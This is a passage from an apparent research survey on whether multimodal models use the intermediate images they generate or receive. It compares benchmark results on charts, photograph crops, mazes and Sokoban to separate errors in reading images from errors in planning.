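| OneCAT-3B | 76.7 | 74.0 | 1.35 | 4.07 |
| OmniGen2 | 86.0 | 79.0 | 1.34 | 2.97 |
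| Show-o2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| ILLUME+ | 80.0 | 58.0 | 1.01 | 4.41 |
| Ovis-U1 | 90.0 | 32.0 | 1.24 | 3.37 |

All six models drew poor pictures, but the effect on accuracy ranged from almost nothing to a loss of 58 points. BAGEL answered 91% of the questions correctly even though its pictures had an average RA below 2, most likely because it could still read the original chart. OneCAT-3B and Ovis-U1 had similar RA scores, yet one lost less than three points and the other lost almost two thirds of its accuracy. The average quality of a model's pictures therefore doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy it loses. Models differ in how much they rely on a bad picture, and some may have trouble following the longer procedure or the required answer format.

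A high AL is weak evidence that the model used the generated image. ILLUME+ had an AL of 4.41 even though its RA was almost the lowest possible. AL also measures whether the answer suits the question and whether the reasoning is coherent, so a model can score well while working mainly from the original chart.

On the benchmark's puzzles and games, the scores were closer together. BAGEL had an RA of 2.66 and an AL of 2.86, and GPT-4o with an image generator had 2.70 and 2.75. *UniG2U-Bench* concludes that good alignment is necessary for pictures to improve accuracy but does not guarantee it. The lack of a guarantee is well supported, since the models often drew well in perception tasks and gained nothing. The evidence that good alignment is necessary is less direct, because it comes from comparing averages across tasks and models, without replacing any pictures. BAGEL's chart results also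 show that poor pictures do not always reduce accuracy.

### Wrong crops of a correct image

The best-known evidence that models ignore their pictures comes from crops of photographs rather than generated images. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that answer questions about small details in large photographs. While reasoning, these models call a zoom tool that crops the photograph and adds the crop to the text.

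Liu and colleagues replaced each crop with one from the wrong place. They moved and resized the model's selection at random until it hardly overlapped with the original one, and kept the text as it was. The visual effect is the resulting change in average accuracy,

$$\mathrm{VE}=\mathbb{E}[A\mid do(V),T]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid V,T]$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $V$ stands for the crops, $T$ for the text, and $do(V)$ for the replacement of the crops. For the textual effect, they left the crops alone and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. The table gives both effects in percentage points on three sets of questions:

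| Questions | Model | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| V* Bench | Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| HR-Bench 4K | DeepEyes | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Pixel-Reasoner | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| HR-Bench 8K | DeepEyes | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Pixel-Reasoner | −3.16 | −0.55 |

All the effects of altered text were statistically significant, and none of the effects of wrong crops were.

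Part of the reason is that many of the original crops were of little use, so replacing them with other useless crops could not do much harm. On V* Bench, GPT-4o judged that Pixel-Reasoner's crops supported its answer in only 26% of cases, and GPT-4o could answer the question correctly from the crops alone in 41%. Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for including crops whether or not the crops showed the right thing.

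They then trained a model with an additional reward for crops that contain enough information to answer the question and little else. On V* Bench, its crops were sufficient in 76% of cases, and wrong crops now lowered accuracy by 3.66 points. The effect of mistakes in the text also grew, to 17.80 points, so the model did not shift its reliance from text to images.

These crops differ from generated states in two ways that matter for planning. The zoom tool copies pixels from the photograph, so a crop can miss the relevant object but cannot add one that isn't there, whereas a generated state can add a wall or remove a hole. The photograph also remains a complete record of the scene, while a puzzle's start image shows only the situation before the first move.

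The comparison between text and crops is uneven for a similar reason. The altered text contained false statements, but the wrong crops mostly just lacked useful detail. In this they resemble the noise images in VGAU-Diag, which also had little consistent effect on Qwen3.6-Plus. An image of the wrong maze, which contains false information, lowered the same model's score by 55 points. The finding that models ignore wrong crops is therefore not a reason to expect planning models to ignore the wrong states they draw.

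## Wrong answers that follow correct images

GPT-4.1 failed about three quarters of the *Uni-MMMU* mazes even when Zou and colleagues gave it correct images in place of generated ones. Correct images rule out drawing errors, so these failures must come from reading the image, choosing the moves or writing the answer.

Suppose the elf in the 3×3 FrozenLake puzzle has moved left, and the picture correctly shows it in row 3, column 2, directly below the gift. If the model takes the elf to be in column 1, it has made a reading error, and it may choose "right" to get below the gift. If the model sees the elf in the correct cell and still chooses "right", it has made a planning error. Both errors can lead to the same wrong move, so we can't tell from the answer which one occurred. The image-to-text score in the MoTiF study has the same limitation.

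### True helper images

On the easy VGAU-Diag puzzles, Zhu and colleagues replaced each model's own helper image with a correct one. The eight open unified multimodal models still scored zero in 29 of the 48 combinations of model and puzzle type, and above 20% in only five. On medium and hard puzzles, LongCat-Next was the only one of the eight to solve any (13.3% of medium mazes and 26.6% of medium Onet boards).

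The models' own helper images led to lower scores than the correct ones in only 12 of the 48 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is visual understanding, not image generation. "Understanding" here covers everything that happens after the image is ready, including planning and writing the answer in the required format.

The near-zero scores support part of this conclusion, because they show that most of these models cannot solve the puzzles even with a correct picture. The count of 12 is much weaker evidence that drawing errors matter little, because in 28 of the 48 comparisons the model scored zero with both images, and a model that cannot plan will fail however good the picture is. In the other 20, the model scored higher with the true helper 12 times, the same seven times and lower once.

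Some of the differences were also large. The table shows the share of easy puzzles solved, in percent, by LongCat-Next and by Nano Banana 2, a stronger proprietary model outside the group of eight:

| Puzzle | LongCat-Next, own helper | LongCat-Next, true helper | Nano Banana 2, own helper | Nano Banana 2, true helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 20 | 60 | 55 | 85 |
| Sokoban | 5 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
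| Path | 15 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| Onet | 5 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| Parking | 10 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Klotski | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

Nano Banana 2 averaged 45% with helper images it drew itself and 72.5% with correct ones. Errors in its drawings therefore lowered its score by 27.5 points, and other failures lowered it by another 27.5.

How much a drawing error costs depends on the model that has to use the drawing. The six Qwen models in the substitution test received helpers from the same sources, so only their ability to read and plan differed. Their scores on easy mazes, in percent, were:

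| Model | No helper | Helper drawn by Nano Banana 2 | True helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 5.0 | 8.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.0 | 35.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.0 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.0 | 58.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 |

The smallest model scored no higher with true helpers than with generated ones, so testing it alone would suggest that better drawing brings no benefit. With true helpers, the 4B model scored 50 points higher and the strongest model 16.7 points higher. The strongest model probably gained less because it could often solve the maze without relying on the helper.

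Most of the eight open models resemble the smallest Qwen model in this respect. More accurate pictures can't help them until they read and plan better, but once they do, drawing may well become the next obstacle.

### One move at a time through true images

Among runs that supplied correct images, accuracy fell most in the step-by-step ones. GPT-5.4 solved 83.3% of the medium mazes when it saw only the start image and reasoned in text. It solved 26.6% when it had to choose one move at a time and received a correct image of the new state after each move.

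The table compares four strong models that read images. The first number in each cell is for medium mazes and the second for hard ones, in percent. "Labelled" means that the pictures also had grid lines and coordinates:

| Model | Text alone | Step by step, true images | Step by step, labelled true images | One labelled helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.3 / 74.0 | 26.6 / 0.0 | 96.6 / 50.0 | 76.6 / 72.0 |
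| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 43.3 / 28.0 | 63.3 / 20.0 | 86.6 / 26.0 | 93.3 / 92.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0 / 24.0 | 23.3 / 0.0 | 60.0 / 22.0 | 93.3 / 82.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 3.3 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 92.0 | 100.0 / 98.0 |

Several features of the procedure could have lowered GPT-5.4's score even if it had read every picture correctly:

- The model commits to a move in every round. When it plans in text, it can explore a dead end and leave it out of the final list.
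- The number of rounds equals the length of the shortest solution. A wrong turn costs at least two extra moves, one out and one back, so the run can no longer succeed.
- The first invalid move ends the run. An invalid move in a written plan also counts as a failure, but the model can check the whole plan before submitting it.
- The step-by-step prompt forbids explanations. The text prompt asks the model to describe its reasoning and confirm that the route avoids the walls.

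Because the model cannot recover from a mistake, a small error rate for each move is enough to ruin most runs. The medium mazes take about 12 moves on average. If each move were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the share of runs with 12 correct moves would be

$$0.9^{12}\approx0.28$$

which is close to GPT-5.4's actual score.

Misreading still seems to have played a large part. GPT-5.4 solved 96.6% of the medium mazes when it used the same procedure with labelled pictures. The labels made positions easier to read without changing the mazes, so the model had probably misjudged positions in the plain pictures. It could evidently read a plain maze well enough to plan from a single reading, but drawing step by step requires a correct reading before every move.

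On hard mazes, labels raised the step-by-step score to only 50%, compared with 74% for text alone. The step-by-step procedure probably became the larger problem because these mazes take 18 to 30 moves.

The other models did not show the same fall on medium mazes. Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro improved by 20 points with true state images, and the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus hardly changed. The growing number of images does not seem to be the main difficulty either. When Zhu and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, only the latest true image instead of all of them, its score on easy mazes fell from 25% to 20%, a difference of one puzzle.

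High scores in this procedure may also be misleading, because the number of rounds reveals the length of the solution. When given correct images, the open model Show-o2 solved 70% of the easy Parking puzzles, compared with none when it worked in text. Its score with images it generated itself had depended entirely on knowing the solution's length, so much of the 70% may too.

### Tests that separate reading from planning

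*Lost in the Grid*, from November 2026, tests reading and planning separately in seven models that read images but do not draw them. It presents every Sokoban and maze board both as an image and as a grid of text characters with the same information. For each task, the difference in accuracy is the visual cost:

$$\Delta_{\text{vis}}=\text{Acc}_{\text{text}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{image}}$$

The tests follow the order in which a planner needs each skill:

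1. Recognition: name the object in a marked cell.
2. Localization: give the row and column of a marked cell.
3. Single-step prediction: say where the player starts, what one given move does and where the player ends up.
4. Tracking: give the player's position after each of 5 to 20 moves.
5. Solving: plan the whole puzzle, either in one answer or a few moves at a time with an updated board.

The diagnosis then checks three possible causes in a fixed order. It first tests the rules with single-step prediction from text, because a model that cannot apply the rules to a text board would fail even if it read images perfectly. In Sokoban, three of the five possible outcomes are blocked moves, and the test questions cover all five equally. A model that never predicts a blocked move can therefore score at most 40%, and a model must score significantly higher than that to pass. The threshold for mazes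 is 66.7%, because only one of three outcomes is a blocked move.

The study next identifies reading as the main problem if a model passes the rule check but has a significant visual cost in recognition or localization, and also in solving a few moves at a time. A model that has no problem with either rules or reading must be failing at planning.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is the clearest case of a reading problem. On mazes, it predicted the result of a single move correctly 88.0% of the time from text, so it passed the rule check. But it located marked cells correctly only 27.1% of the time from images, compared with 77.5% from text.

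The researchers then added a ruler, with row numbers beside the board and column numbers above it, and left the cells unchanged. Localization rose to 77.9%, so the main difficulty was counting rows and columns. The same change helped the model solve mazes in a single answer:

| Condition | Cells located correctly (%) | Mazes solved in one answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Image with ruler | 77.9 | 38.7 |
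| Text | 77.5 | 48.9 |
| Image, after training only the vision part | 95.4 | 67.1 |

The ruler closed 71% of the gap in solve rate between image and text. The last row shows the model after training on 20,000 questions about reading Sokoban boards, which included no mazes, moves or plans. The part of the model that reasons in text stayed frozen, so its ability to plan cannot have improved. The model must therefore have failed most of the newly solved mazes before because it misread them.

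The trained model solved more mazes from images than from text, where it solved 52.0%. Providing the board as text therefore doesn't ensure that the model reads it perfectly. The model also miscounted characters, and comparing results between the two formats doesn't capture any reading errors that occur with both.

A model that learns to read state images drawn in one style may still misread those drawn in another. On mazes that a different program had drawn for the VSP benchmark, the trained model's success fell from 49.3% to 17.5%.

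Low scores can hide reading problems in this study, as they can in VGAU-Diag. InternVL3.5-8B, playing a few moves at a time, solved 5.3% of the Sokoban levels from text and 0.4% from images, a difference of only 4.9 points. The reading problem became visible on mazes, which are easier to plan. The model could plan well enough to solve 65.8% of them from text, but it solved only 8.9% from images.

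A model can also locate objects correctly and still answer incorrectly. After similar training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct located every marked cell in the Sokoban images, but its accuracy in predicting single moves stayed at 20.7%, close to chance. When the researchers replaced the board with a statement of what the two cells ahead of the player contained, its accuracy was 96.3%. The model could apply the rules when given the contents of the relevant cells, but it could not work out which cells those were, even when the board was presented as text.

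### Bad decisions from well-read boards

GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash show the opposite pattern, in that they read images well but plan imperfectly. In the interactive Sokoban test, they made up to three moves at a time and then saw an accurate image of the new board. They failed 71 of their 450 runs, and 67 of those failures ended with a push that made the level unsolvable.

Misreading the images does not explain most of these failures. Both models predicted the results of single moves from images almost perfectly, and replacing the images with text boards did not significantly change how many levels they solved. With the same interactive procedure, they solved 99.6% and 100% of mazes, where the player can always turn back.

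GPT-6.1 did better on mazes when it worked with updated boards than when it gave a single answer (99.6% compared with 89.3%), whereas GPT-5.4 did much worse on VGAU-Diag's medium mazes when it moved step by step. Some of this difference may be because GPT-6.1 is newer or because its mazes were easier. GPT-6.1 could also take up to three times as many moves as the shortest route required, so it could recover from a wrong turn.

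The style of the pictures may also matter. GPT-6.1 located 97.5% of the marked cells on maze boards with textured tiles and grid lines, but only 43.3% on boards with flat colours and no grid lines. With a ruler, it located 88.8% on the flat-coloured boards. The VGAU-Diag mazes also use flat colours, which may be one reason labels helped GPT-5.4 so much.

### What a correct picture can establish

A correct generated image is good evidence that the model had the right information when it drew the image, but it does not prove that the model later read the image correctly or used it to choose the next move. If an evaluator supplies the image, its correctness is not evidence that the model had the right information either.

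*ThinkMorph-SSL* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that BAGEL made almost no use of correct images. On 500 spatial questions, the model scored 47.4% with text reasoning and 41.2% when it also had to generate an image. Replacing the generated image with a correct one raised the score only to 42.0%, a gain of four questions. Zeller and colleagues found in *MentisOculi* that other models can benefit from correct intermediate images.

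Gu and colleagues then trained BAGEL to draw intermediate images and reason from them. An AI judge checked these images for critical defects without seeing the final answers. On problems from the training set, 15.4% of answers were wrong after an image without critical defects, compared with 40.7% after an image with them. On a separate benchmark, the figures were 47.4% and 67.8%. Some of the images without critical defects may have been accurate without showing what the question required.

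A model can also depend on its pictures without benefiting from them. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four models request changes to an image, such as a highlighted object or an extra line, which a separate program then drew. They compared the answers with those from runs where the models made requests but never saw the results. Even when the drawing fully matched the request, seeing it spoiled about as many answers as it corrected. The net effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 percentage points on diagrams to a gain of 0.9 on real-world images.

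Yet when Yan and colleagues substituted plausible but wrong drawings, each model changed between 32.7% and 54.2% of its answers. Some would probably have changed on a second run anyway, but accuracy on 3D scenes also fell by more than ten points, so the drawings did affect some answers. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct used information from the drawings most often and had the lowest accuracy of the four models.

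The text accompanying a picture does not show conclusively how a model used the picture. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with false statements, a model sometimes concluded in its reasoning that the false claim was true but still gave the correct final answer. It then typically started the task again in the text after its reasoning and answered from the image. A more direct test for a planning model would be to move the elf by one cell in an otherwise correct picture and check whether the model's next move suits the elf's new position.
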